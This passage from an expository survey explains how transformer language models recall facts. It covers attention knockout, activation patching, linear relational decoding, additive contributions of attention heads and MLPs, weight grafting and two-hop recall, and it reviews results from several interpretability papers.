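In the standard account, attention heads first copy information from "is owned" to "by", so that the vector there comes to represent a request for an owner. In a higher layer, a head multiplies this vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a *query*, and multiplies the vector at each earlier position by a matrix $W_K$ to get a *key*. It then scores each position by how well the two match. For "Music", the score is

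$$\frac{(x_{\text{by}} W_Q)\cdot(x_{\text{Music}} W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights. With $A_h$ for the weight on "Music" and $W_{VO}^h$ for the head's combined value and output matrices, the head's direct contribution to the score of a word $w$ is

$$c_h(w) = A_h \,\left(x_{\text{Music}}\, W_{VO}^{h}\cdot u_w\right)$$

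where $u_w$ is the vector for $w$ in the model's output matrix.

Because of the causal mask, the part in brackets is the same whatever the prompt asks about "Beats Music". The relation can only change $A_h$, which controls how much a head reads from "Music" but not what it copies from there. To select an attribute this way, the model therefore needs specialised heads. Suppose one head's bracket gives "Apple" a score of 4 and another's gives "streaming" a score of 4. If "is owned by" sets the heads' weights on "Music" to 0.6 and 0.1, "Apple" gets 2.4 and "streaming" gets 0.4.

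The relation could also help without guiding any attention head. Other components could raise the scores of all plausible owners, and "Apple" would get the highest score because the subject's vector raises its score too. Both mechanisms may operate in the same model, and much of the evidence on extraction fits either one.

### Blocking attention

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find the layers in which the last position needs to read from the subject and from the relation. They blocked attention from the last position in nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens reduced it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the relation's tokens in just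 one layer had no noticeable effect, so the last position probably reads the relation over several layers.

Most of the subject information that reaches the last position comes from the last subject token. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to any other subject token, GPT-2 XL's prediction was usually preserved. When they let it attend to only an earlier subject token instead, the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100%.

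GPT models depend heavily on the first position of a text, whatever token is there, which partly explains the size of these effects. Many prompts begin with the subject, so blocking the subject often blocks that position too. When the first position was left open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J (counted from 1), the drop from blocking the relation was less than 5% instead of about 20%. The two peaks still appeared in the same order.

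### Relation before entity

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) measured this order in four newer models by activation patching. The prompts cover eight tasks, including capitals, languages, chemical symbols, plurals and past tenses. To transfer a relation, Agarwal takes the vector at the last position of a prompt about the language of France and inserts it at the last position of a prompt about the capital of France. The transfer succeeds if the model answers "French" instead of "Paris". To transfer an entity, Agarwal uses a vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan and checks whether the model answers "Tokyo".

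Agarwal tested every other layer. The onset of a transfer is the first tested layer at which the success rate exceeds a threshold there and at the next tested layer. The table gives the results for the main threshold of 0.4 and, in the last column, the gap for a threshold of 0.5. (The layer numbers may differ by one from those in other papers.)

| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap | Gap at 0.5 |
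|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 6 |

The gap spans 5 to 8 of the layers Agarwal tested. The paper gives it as 10 to 16 "tested layers", but those figures are differences between layer numbers. The relation came first for every model at all four thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5, so the order is much more robust than the size of the gap.

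The vector can carry the relation without carrying an answer. In a control experiment, Agarwal took the vector from a prompt about the language of Japan and inserted it into a prompt about the capital of France. At the layer where this worked best in each model, the output combined the new relation with the original country, as in "French", in 79 to 86% of cases. It matched the answer to the prompt that supplied the vector, as in "Japanese", in at most 11%.

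Information about the entity is available at its own token long before it appears at the last position. When Agarwal replaced the vector at the entity's token in the early and middle layers, the answer changed in 90 to 100% of cases, while replacing the vector at the last position had almost no effect. In late layers, the answer changed in 2 to 4% of cases when the replacement was at the entity's token and 88 to 97% when it was at the last position.

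However, each onset shows when the model has mostly finished reading the relation or the entity, not when that information first arrives. After a patch in the middle of the network, heads in higher layers can still read "France" and "capital" from the prompt and undo the change, so a patch succeeds reliably only once most of this reading is over. The onsets therefore show that the model finishes reading the relation well before it finishes reading the entity. Also, in a prompt like "The capital of France is", the relation comes before the entity, so the vector at "France" may already favour "Paris", and patching it could transfer a finished answer.

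### How often attention delivers the answer

Blocking attention shows that something important moves from the subject to the last position, but it could be the attribute or just the name. To tell which, Geva and colleagues applied the output matrix to what each attention layer adds at the last position. They counted an *extraction event* whenever the top-scoring token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer produced an extraction event for 68.2% of prompts, and at least one MLP did for 31.3%. The figures for GPT-J were 76.7% and 41%. Extraction is therefore more common in attention layers, though late MLPs at the last position evidently also contribute to recall.

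An extraction event can occur without the last position attending to the subject. When all attention from the last position to the subject was blocked, an attention layer still ranked the answer first for 30.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts. Some of these answers may be easy to guess from the relation, and in other cases information about the subject may already have reached a word like "owned". When the last position could attend only to itself and the last subject token, the rate was 44.4%. The measure can also miss extraction, because several layers could each raise the answer's score without any of them ranking it first.

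Just before an extraction event, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was 999.5 out of about 50,000 tokens, and the attention output moved it to first place, so attention doesn't simply pass on the most prominent word in that vector. The change may be smaller than these figures suggest, for two reasons. A few very low rankings can dominate an average, so the typical rank may be much better. The answer could also already be prominent in a form that the head's matrices can read but vocabulary projection misses, in which case the head would be converting the answer's form as well as selecting it.

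Geva and colleagues also linked extraction to enrichment. When they gave the attention layers of GPT-2 XL outdated vectors for the subject, taken from the input or an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Outdated vectors for the other tokens did less harm. The extraction rate was only 0.05 with their input vectors, but already 0.59 with their vectors from after the first layer. The relation's words seem to need little processing before attention can use them, while the subject's vector keeps becoming more useful for many layers.

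### Do attention heads store facts?

The heads described so far retrieve what MLPs added earlier, but a head's trained weights, $W_{VO}$, could also contain associations. To check, Geva and colleagues multiplied the input vectors of a subject's tokens by a head's $W_{VO}$ and looked at the ten highest-scoring words. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head that mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. For example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL maps "iPod" to "Apple". These mappings are spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts, and their strongest mappings include hundreds of associations, such as "Chicago" with "Illinois".

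The head in layer 37 comes close to storing a fact in the sense defined earlier, but the input vector for "iPod" may already contain information about Apple, in which case the head only makes it readable. Other mappings are general hints from names and require no information about a particular person. One head links "van" to "Amsterdam", which happens to give the right answer for Philippus van Limborch, and another links "Sven" to "Swedish".

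Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, applied the same idea to 20 relations in six models, including Llama-3.1 70B. For each head, they calculated how often it maps, say, a country's name to its capital:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{pairs for which the capital is among the country's top } k \text{ words}}{\text{all country–capital pairs}}$$

with $k$ set to 10 for most models and 25 for the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. They then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero. Accuracy on capitals fell from 0.97 to 0.00, compared with 0.95 after they removed random heads. Accuracy on other tasks barely changed, so the removal hadn't simply broken the model.

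Removing these heads shows that the model needs them. A head that only carried capitals from one position to another would be just as necessary, so evidence that heads store these facts has to come from the weights. That evidence is reasonably good for countries and capitals, where both names are often single tokens and one head can cover many pairs. It is weaker for relations such as products and their makers. In Llama-3.1 8B, the score computed from the weights correlates at 0.85 with the heads' actual output for capitals, but only at about 0.5 for products.

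Attention heads can store facts. *Physics of Language Models* showed this with trained models that had no MLPs, and *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a single attention layer that recalls facts perfectly, using one head for the subject and another for the relation. Ordinary models probably store some associations in their attention heads, especially between common single-token names, in addition to those the MLPs supply.

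### A linear map from subject to answer

If a head's attention weight stayed the same for every subject, its output would be a linear function of the subject's vector. This raises the question of whether the whole path from subject to answer is roughly linear for a given relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with the map

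$$R(s) = Ws + b$$

Here $s$ is the vector at the last subject token after some intermediate layer, such as the one for Miles Davis. $R(s)$ approximates the model's final vector at the last position, which the output matrix should map to "trumpet". Each relation has its own $W$ and $b$.

They derive both from the model itself instead of training them on answers. Let $F(s)$ be the final vector that the model actually computes. Its *Jacobian* $J$ is the matrix of derivatives, which gives the change in each coordinate of $F(s)$ for a small change in each coordinate of $s$. Near a known example $s_i$,

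$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i(s - s_i) = J_i s + \left(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right)$$

This already has the form $Ws + b$. Hernandez and colleagues average it over eight examples of the relation:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i \qquad\qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right)$$

The resulting $W$ underestimates how much the output changes between subjects, by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3 in the four relations for which they report this factor. They therefore multiply $W$ by a constant $\beta$, which is 2.25 for GPT-J.

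*Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same first token. Hernandez and colleagues tried 47 relations, and in GPT-J almost half of them scored above 60%. Adjective superlatives reached about 93%, capitals 84 to 87% and athletes' sports 78 to 81%, depending on the wording of the prompt. Occupations reached only 41 to 46%. For company CEOs, no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J named the CEOs of 69 companies correctly. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), which used a different test on two models, also found that linearity holds for some relations and that rephrasing the question makes little difference.

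To test whether the model uses what the map reads, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. If $o$ is the final vector for "trumpet" and $o'$ the one for "guitar", then adding

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

to the vector for Miles Davis should make the model answer "guitar". $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that ignores the directions in which $W$ has little effect. With the layer and the inverse tuned for each relation, such edits worked in 81% of cases on average, and they did about as well as inserting the complete vector of a guitarist. They often worked even for relations with low faithfulness, which suggests that a linear map can find a useful direction without reproducing the model's whole computation.

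How well the maps work also depends on which layer $s$ comes from. For athletes' sports in GPT-J, the map works with vectors from about layer 7 to layer 17, but its faithfulness collapses in later layers. The collapse doesn't happen when the prompt has no words for the relation and the sport directly follows the name. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that, in later layers, information used to predict the next word replaces information about the athlete in the vector at the end of the name.

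### Why some relations are linear

The CEO result might mean that the model recalls some facts by a more complicated process. Hernandez and colleagues note that the relations with the lowest faithfulness have people or companies as answers, and suggest that a single layer can't represent so many possible answers linearly. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, offer another explanation. In OLMo-3-7B, they found faithfulness of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers, and asked whether the difference lies in how prominent each fact is in the subject's vector.

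They put each subject into the neutral prompt "… is known for" and used Jacobians to estimate which words its vector promotes there. They then checked how highly this estimate ranked the model's answer to the actual question, such as the name of the capital. Across 28 relations, the typical rank correlated with the linear map's faithfulness at 0.74, even though the estimate used no information about the relation. The correlation was positive in all seven models they tested and lowest in GPT-J, at 0.43. A linear map therefore tends to work for attributes that the subject's vector promotes even when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

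The attributes rate, which Geva and colleagues used to measure enrichment, doesn't predict faithfulness in this way. Its correlation with faithfulness was −0.40 in OLMo-3-7B and close to zero or negative in the other six models. A vector can promote many related words without making a particular fact easy to extract.

The number of possible answers also matters. A map for the typical gender of a first name can succeed by choosing between two words, even though people aren't known for the gender of their name. For the map from people to their fathers, almost every answer is different, and faithfulness was even lower than the prominence of the answers would predict. Some high scores are also misleading because the test considers only the first token. For 54 of 91 people, OLMo-3-7B answered the question about their university with "University", which the map could match without identifying any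 university.

Rohweder and colleagues also combined parts of different maps. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they added the constant $b$ from the capital map to the term $Ws$ from the largest-city map. This mixture named the capital for 12 countries, as many as the intact capital map did, while the constant alone never named one. For the sports of 24 athletes, combining the constant from the sport map with the term from the playing-position map got 21 right, compared with 22 for the intact sport map. In these cases, $Ws$ seems to supply facts about the subject largely regardless of the question, and $b$ determines which kind of fact ranks highest. The experiment covers only two pairs of closely related questions, but it suggests that much of the model's selection of attributes may happen by addition.

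### Adding up partial evidence

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found such addition inside the model itself. They studied 106 prompts about ten relations, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. Because the final score of a word is a sum over components, and a head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, they could calculate how much each head adds to a word's score from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's tokens. They describe four sources of evidence:

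- *Subject heads* read mainly from the subject and promote its attributes. One head in layer 22 (counted from 0) promotes "basketball" for basketball players and no other sport.
- *Relation heads* read mainly from the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a long list of sports, whoever the subject is.
- *Mixed heads* read from both.
- MLPs at the last position promote many possible answers to the relation, without favouring the right one.

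Chughtai and colleagues classify a head as a subject or relation head if one group of tokens contributes, on average, more than ten times as much as the other. They acknowledge that this boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

The following sum uses invented numbers for "Beats Music is owned by".

| Source | Apple | Google | streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Relation heads | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
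| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MLPs | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

With the subject heads alone, "streaming" would rank highest, and with the relation heads or the MLPs alone, "Google" would. "Apple" has the highest total because every source adds to its score. If these were the only three words, softmax would give "Apple" a probability of 82%. Without the subject heads, "Apple" and "Google" would tie at 3.5.

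The same thing happens within a single mixed head in Pythia 2.8B. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the head adds 0.397 to the score of "basketball" from the subject's tokens, barely more than the 0.354 it adds to "football". From the relation's tokens, it adds 1.082 to "games" and 1.026 to "basketball". In total, "basketball" comes first with 1.427 and "games" second with 1.354.

Across all prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the score. Suppression matters more when a question has several right answers and the model has already given some of them. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that most heads then help both to promote answers and to suppress the ones already given.

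The model's runner-up answers also fit the additive account. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", Pythia 2.8B ranks "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. "Belgium" is a country, as the prompt asks for, but not the one the tower is in. "Paris" is correct information about the tower's location, but it is a city.

### Steering or adding?

The additive account gives the query less control over what attention extracts than the standard account, in which the relation at the last position determines it. Many subject heads in Pythia 2.8B read from the subject whatever the prompt asks, so they boost "basketball" even when the question is which country Michael Jordan comes from. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that the relation steers, all of which deal with facts about countries. One in layer 17, for example, reads more from the subject when the prompt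 asks for a country or city.

Attention knockout can't distinguish the two mechanisms, because blocking the relation's tokens would both prevent the model from forming the right query and remove whatever the relation heads add to the scores. A better test would hold each head's attention to the subject fixed while changing the relation. If the model still switched to the right answer, addition would be enough to explain the switch. The evidence for addition comes mainly from one model and from common answers such as sports and countries, which leaves out the long and unusual names for which linear maps fail.

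Larger models may not keep the sources so separate. In Pythia 6.9B, one head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while reading only from the relation's tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped those tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete. Information about the athlete had evidently reached the word "sport" before the head read from it. This would also explain how attention in GPT-2 XL can sometimes produce the answer without reading directly from the subject.

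Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested whether the outputs of attention heads reveal which relation the model is processing. They trained linear probes on four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five examples for each of five relations. Probes that received each head's contribution separately identified the relation in 90 to 91% of cases, compared with 75 to 87% for probes that received the attention state combined across heads. When the probes received only the part of each head's contribution that came from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65%, compared with 20% for chance.

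The drop to 65% suggests that much of the information about the relation comes from tokens other than the subject's last one, as expected under the additive account. The remaining accuracy could mean that the relation affects how heads read the subject, but there are simpler explanations. For example, a probe could detect that the subject is a star and predict that the relation is about its constellation. The prompts also showed the whole sentence with blanks before the model filled in the names, so the subject's vector could already contain information about the relation.

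The probes' performance varied widely across the 16 relations they had to distinguish. For Llama-3.1 8B, the F1 score was 99% for "constellation" but only 40% for the vaguer "part of". Probes were more precise for relations they could identify from a few heads than for those that required many. Popovič and Färber stress that these are the heads the probe relies on, and the model may use others.

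## Recall at other tokens and in later layers

According to the standard account, a model adds facts to the vector at the end of a name regardless of the question, and attention later selects one of them. If the name comes first, as in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the causal mask prevents the vector at "Merkel" from depending on "mother tongue". In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the vector can depend on it, so the early MLPs could look up only her language. Or the model could postpone the lookup, copy little more than the name to the last position and find the language there.

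### When the question comes before the name

Geva and colleagues separated their attention knockout results by whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt. Information about the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers in both cases. Blocking attention from the last position to the relation hurt predictions more when the relation came first. This counts against the idea that the model looks up only the requested fact in such prompts, since the last position would then have little need for information directly from the relation. But the relation in these prompts usually includes the first token, which GPT models depend on regardless of what that token is, so the comparison doesn't settle much.

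In Agarwal's more informative control experiment, inserting a middle-layer vector from a prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France could change the answer to "French". The first prompt doesn't mention France, so "French" had to come from the vector at "France", either directly or through a later lookup. That vector already included information from the word "capital", yet the model could still use it to answer a question about language. So processing the relation before the name doesn't remove the other facts from the name's vector, at least in easy cases like this one.

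Word order may have a subtler effect. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, at the last position, the relation takes effect before the subject does. The gap is smaller when the relation comes first in the prompt, as in "Tell me that the capital of France is", than when the subject comes first, as in "Given France, the capital of this one is". The paper suggests that the cause may be a bias in how models attend to different positions. Another possible explanation is that a name needs less processing once the relation has narrowed down what to look for.

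Words before a name can change how the model represents it. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where changing the year to 2020 changes the answer from Real Madrid to Juventus. They used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and only facts for which the model correctly gave different answers for different years. When they stopped the name's tokens from attending to the year in the early and middle layers, the right answer became less likely. When they copied the vector at the name's last token from one year's run into another's, the score of the first year's answer rose, the score of the second year's answer fell, and the scores of other years' answers hardly changed.

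Most of the moved vector's effect is specific to the subject. Niwa and colleagues tested whether the vector carried only a date, which later layers then used, by estimating each year's effect from other subjects and adding that estimate in place of the vector. The estimate reproduced at most about a quarter of the original effect. Google DeepMind could still recover an athlete's sport after deleting all the text before the name. The two results are compatible because a player's club depends on the year, but their sport rarely does.

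In these prompts the relation still came after the name, so the vector at "Ronaldo" was specific to 2010 but not to the question about clubs. The relation affected which heads read from that vector much more than the year did, and the heads most sensitive to the relation helped to produce the right answer. This is better evidence for steering than Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia 2.8B, where many heads read from the subject regardless of the relation in the prompt.

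The year also affects the answer by a second route. From the middle layers onwards, the last position reads the year directly, and MLPs in the upper layers use it to favor the right answer. On most prompts, the model used both routes, and their effects added up.

### A lookup at the last position

Patching is poorly suited to finding the place where a fact enters, because a patched vector carries everything that earlier layers added to it. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, swap weights instead. They train a model further on new facts (fine-tuning), keep a copy of the original, and switch between the two sets of weights while the model processes a prompt:

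$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases}\theta_c^{\text{old}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t)=0\\ \theta_c^{\text{new}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t)=1\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is a component, such as one matrix in layer 12, $t$ is a token position, and the researchers choose each $\gamma_c(t)$. A token can still attend to earlier positions, even if the model processed those positions with different weights.

Suppose a fine-tuned model has learned an invented co-star for Brad Pitt, and the prompt is "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". If the new weights process only "Brad Pitt" and the model names the co-star, the new weights added the fact at those tokens and the old weights extracted it. If the new weights process only the last token, the vector at "Pitt" comes from a model that never saw the fact, so a correct answer means the model looked up the fact at the last position.

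Both routes exist. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on 1,000 such pairs, with about ten texts for each. In some cases either route alone was enough. The models performed almost as well with the new weights only at the name and the last position as with the new weights everywhere, and accuracy was near zero when the new weights were used everywhere except those two places. The last-position route was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, while GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest route through the name. That may be one reason research on GPT-2 XL led to an account centred on enrichment.

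The scoring is generous, since a model passes if the first token of the right name is among its top five predictions. The paper prints five random examples for Gemma with the new weights at the last token only. The right name is in the top five in four of them but comes first in only one, and "John" is among the top two wrong guesses in four. So the late lookup often narrows down the answer without ranking the right name first.

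To find out which part of the network performs this lookup, Nief and colleagues used the *reversal curse*, in which a model that learns only "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" usually can't complete the sentence when it starts with Cage. They trained one model on a single direction, so that it learned the form of the task but not the reversed facts, and another on both directions. Then they moved parts of the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, moving the MLPs and the attention output matrices (which write the heads' results into the residual stream) was nearly enough for the first model to complete the reversed sentences, and moving only those in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance. The attention weights that determine where the heads read from hardly mattered. Geva and colleagues had found that removing attention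 harms recall more than removing MLPs, but removing attention cuts the last position off from the name, which would ruin recall wherever the fact is stored.

These results concern facts learned in fine-tuning, which may be stored in different places from facts learned in a model's original training. Gentler fine-tuning weakened each route by itself. So did replacing the templates with Wikipedia articles about twenty recent films, although the two routes together still nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model. The experiments show that a transformer can look up a fact at the last position when the name's representation doesn't contain it, but not how often models recall facts from their original training this way.

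Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe such a route for ordinary facts. Their main example is GPT-2 small (12 layers, counted from 0) with prompts about 15 countries and their capitals. Two heads, in layers 9 and 10, copy the country's name to the last position, where "France" becomes readable after layer 9. In layer 10, the MLP pushes "Paris" ahead of "France". Lv and colleagues compare this to a function, `get_capital`, that takes the country as its input. They approximate the MLP's output as

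$$\tilde m = b + \sum_h w_h a_h + w_r x$$

where $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ in the same layer, $x$ is the vector that entered the layer, the $w$'s are single numbers and $b$ is a constant vector. In layer 10, they project $b$ onto the plane that contains the output vectors of "France" and "Paris". The projection points almost exactly from "France" to "Paris", with a cosine similarity of 0.946.

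If anything, this approximation is evidence against a lookup in the MLP. The cross-validation implies that $b$ is the same for all countries, so it can push countries toward capitals in general, but neither it nor the single numbers can map France to Paris and Germany to Berlin. Yet when Lv and colleagues replaced the real MLP outputs with the approximation, the capital's average score barely changed (13.08 versus 13.15). The information about *which* capital must have reached the MLP from elsewhere. The head in layer 9 is a plausible source, because its weights map some countries to their capitals.

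*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) proposes a compromise with four stages, based on Llama 2-7B (layers counted from 0). In "Mozart's mother is", MLPs first enrich the vector at "Mozart". Second, attention extracts from that vector the features of Mozart that are relevant to both "Maria" and "Leopold". Third, deeper MLPs enrich the vectors at "mother" and at the last position. Finally, attention and MLPs there combine Mozart's features with the relation to get "Maria". The first two stages mostly use knowledge in layers 7 to 20, and the last two use layers 20 to 31.

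Yu and colleagues checked that the vector at "Mozart" doesn't favour the mother over the father, whereas the later vectors do. This is true of any transformer, because the mask prevents the "Mozart" position from attending to "mother". The check therefore can't show whether the deeper layers add knowledge about the family or only select from what the name's vector already contains. Activation patching confirmed that all three positions matter, but it doesn't show which of these is happening either.

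### When the last token of a name matters less

Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a different challenge in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They asked two 8-billion-parameter Llama-based models which of two compounds belongs to a given drug group. They then changed the group, for example from "vasoconstrictor agents" to "bronchoconstrictor agents", so that the other compound became the right answer, and patched vectors between the two prompts. Patching MLP outputs in the first ten or so layers had the strongest effect at tokens in the middle of the group's name. The average maximum effect there was 0.76, on a scale where 1 means a complete switch, compared with 0.80 at the last token of the prompt. The last token of the group's name had a much smaller effect.

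The example suggests one explanation. Both names end in "agents", so patching that token in the early layers changes little, while patching an earlier token replaces the part of the name that differs. The compounds also come after the group's name, so their tokens can attend to "vasoconstrictor" directly. In the standard account, the last token is important because the model needs the complete name to identify a person or a company, but a descriptive phrase may already be clear before it ends. Testing groups whose names differ only in their last token would help separate the two explanations.

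Khwaja and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish two pairs of drug groups, such as adrenergic alpha-agonists and alpha-antagonists. Probes on single tokens performed near chance, while probes on the sum of all the group's tokens were almost perfect, even before the first layer. They conclude that the meaning is spread across tokens, but a probe could succeed here without any information about pharmacology. Each class is a single fixed phrase, so the input vectors of its tokens add up to nearly the same sum every time, and the probe only has to tell two phrases apart. Probes on single tokens do badly partly because the two phrases share most of their words.

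### Two lookups in one pass

The timing of recall matters more in two-step questions. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without writing intermediate steps, a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, the *bridge entity*, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If only the early layers can look up facts, the model may identify Lennon at too late a layer to look up his wife.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) tested this idea on six models, leaving out questions that a model could answer without the song or without the word "performer". The researchers used Patchscopes to have each model describe its own vectors. Descriptions of the vector at "Imagine" often named Lennon, and Ono appeared in later layers, at the last position.

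They then tried *back-patching* on questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. They saved a vector from a higher layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the vector at the same position in a lower layer. The vector then passes again through layers that may be able to look up the missing fact.

The table gives the average layer at which each entity first appeared, and the share of wrong answers that back-patching could correct. (Layer numbers may differ by one from those in other papers.)

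| Model | Layers | Lennon, right answers | Lennon, wrong answers | Ono, right answers | Corrected at "Imagine" | Corrected at last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
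| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

("Lennon" and "Ono" stand for the bridge entity and the answer in all the questions.)

Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has about 500 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed 39% of the time. Neighbouring pairs aren't independent, and the successes cluster in particular layers, so luck probably doesn't explain all the corrections. But a comparison with vectors from unrelated prompts would show how much of the gain comes from disturbing a model that already ranked the right answer second. The timing evidence is also mixed, because in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model went on to answer wrongly.

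Yu and colleagues explain the failures differently, using the reverse word order. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the vector at "mother" can't depend on "spouse", so the model processes that position as if the question were about Mozart's mother. They gave Llama 2-7B 568 questions in which all three entities were people. It answered 52.3% correctly, named the bridge entity ("Maria") in 42.4%, and gave the first person's own spouse or equivalent ("Constanze") in 5.3%. When the model was wrong, the last position drew more heavily on high-layer information at "mother". This information activated some knowledge of Maria's spouse in layers 28 to 31, but it raised the score of "Maria" even more. On this explanation, the late layers can perform the second lookup, but the bridge entity scores higher than the result. Yu and colleagues improved accuracy in four language models by letting lower layers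 attend to higher-layer vectors from other positions.

Two-step recall can also succeed. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas become active as an intermediate step, and replacing them with features for California changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This shows that the model used the bridge entity, not just that the entity could be read from its activations. The paper also reports a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the one through Texas.

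Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, doubt that models usually resolve the steps in order. They again used Patchscopes, testing GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. Two-step questions showed the expected order. But on four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer first appeared at the last position at layer 4.2 on average. The first bridge entity appeared at the subject later, at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can recall a likely answer from the wording of the whole question before it has worked through the steps.

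Their own interventions make this hard to accept for Llama 3. Corrupting the early layers had a much weaker effect at the last few tokens than at the subject, so the early answer was readable but apparently not very important. In GPT-J the effect was stronger at the last tokens, but the final answer to four-step questions appeared well after the first bridge entity (layer 9.5 against 5.4). The descriptions that Patchscopes produces from early layers are also noisy, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and could sometimes name a common answer by luck. They filtered the descriptions to reduce this problem.

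Controlling what the model learns gives a cleaner test. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-step questions. They left 5% of the facts out of the two-step questions, so those facts appeared in training only on their own. The model learned them all. On new two-step questions, it eventually did well even when the first step needed one of these facts, but it stayed near chance when the second step did.

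Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to how the layers divide the work. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers, starting at layer 5 (counted from 1), only convert it into an output. A linear map imitates this conversion almost perfectly. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact. The upper layers can't use knowledge stored in the lower layers, so they can look up only facts that training required them to use in the second step.

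Zhang and colleagues' remedy supports this explanation. They made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so that the model could apply the same knowledge twice. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was one of the 5%, and to 84% when both were. With a Llama-style model and real facts in ordinary sentences, the figures were 74% and 62%. The results are good evidence that depth can limit access to a fact, but they also show that training can make facts available in upper layers. A large model trained on the same fact in many contexts may well be able to look it up at several depths.

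Models gain this ability slowly from scale alone. In a 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu tested models on a birth-year question that left the intermediate person unnamed. Most scored near chance. Only the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, did slightly better, and that advantage mostly vanished when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Larger models may do better, and any model can avoid the problem by writing out the intermediate step. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the name enters at the first layer, and every layer is available for the second lookup.

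## What it means to say that a fact is stored in a layer

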